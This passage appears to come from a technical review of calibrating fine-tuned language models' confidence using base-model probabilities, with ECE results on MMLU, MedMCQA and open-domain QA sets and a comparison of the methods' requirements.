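The methods described so far need correct answers, which can be expensive to obtain in fields such as medicine. If the base model is still well calibrated, its probabilities may work as a substitute. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's option probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions.

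Matching on all the questions makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose there are two options and the base model gives only 0.4 to the one that the tuned model prefers. A higher temperature can lower the tuned model's confidence towards 0.5 but never below it, so the best match on this question is an infinite temperature. (The paper states this result for any number of options, but with more than two it needs a stronger condition.) Luo and colleagues therefore use only the set $S$ of questions on which both models pick the same option:

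$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \sum_{x \in S}\sum_{i} p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{\mathrm{softmax}(u(x)/\tau)_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option $i$ and $u$ contains the tuned model's logits. They fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and averaged the resulting ECEs.

| Tuned model | Before | Temperature from labels | Temperature from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
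| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

The two kinds of temperature worked about equally well, but the labelled version was fitted on few labels, since MMLU averages fewer than 30 validation questions per subject. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because many subjects have only about 100 test questions.

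The guide can come from a different family than the model it calibrates. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070, and two smaller base models lowered it nearly as much. On the same test, the method also lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 for the SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.251 to 0.054 for the DPO version.

For free text, Tan and colleagues use the base model's average token probability as the confidence in the tuned model's answer. A variant needs less compute because it avoids running the full base model. Instead, a trained linear map converts the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's, and the base model's output layer is then applied. The table shows ECE averaged over tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B.

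| Question set | Tuned model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Linear map | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Using the base model's probabilities reduced calibration error on all five datasets, but on three of them it left a large error that calibrating with labels could mostly remove. The method works well only where the base model's confidence in the answers is accurate. MMLU is the exception, where temperature scaling did poorly, perhaps because of a bad fit.

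The linear map generalized to unfamiliar questions much better than a fitted temperature did, and for Llama its ECE barely changed on average. A single linear step recovers most of the information behind good calibration from the tuned model's internal state, which supports the idea that tuning does not erase that information.

### What each method requires

The choice among these methods depends mainly on what a developer or user has access to.

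| Method | Correct answers needed | Access needed | Evidence on what it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | Probabilities of the options or tokens | Top answer unchanged by design |
| CFT | Yes | Weights | Accuracy and conversational quality about the same or better |
| SFT after reinforcement learning | Yes | Weights | Average accuracy rose on the tasks used in training |
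| Label smoothing | Example responses | Weights, during SFT | Accuracy nearly unchanged on three tests |
| Temperature from base model | No | Tuned model's option probabilities and a base model | Top answer unchanged by design |
| Base model's token probabilities | No | The answer's text and a base model | Answer unchanged by design |
| Linear map to base model | No | Internal states of both models for training, and the base model's output layer | Answer unchanged by design |

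A company that owns the model's weights and has labelled questions can use any of these methods. A user whose interface returns token probabilities can fit a temperature, with or without labels. If the interface returns only text, a base model from another developer could score the answers, but Tan and colleagues tested only matching pairs of models.

Methods that adjust only the recorded confidence do not change the wording of the answer. If a model writes that the capital of Australia is definitely Sydney, temperature scaling may lower the recorded confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, but the reader still sees "definitely" and won't see the new number unless the software displays it. Changing the certainty expressed in the text takes further training, for example with rewards based on a proper scoring rule.
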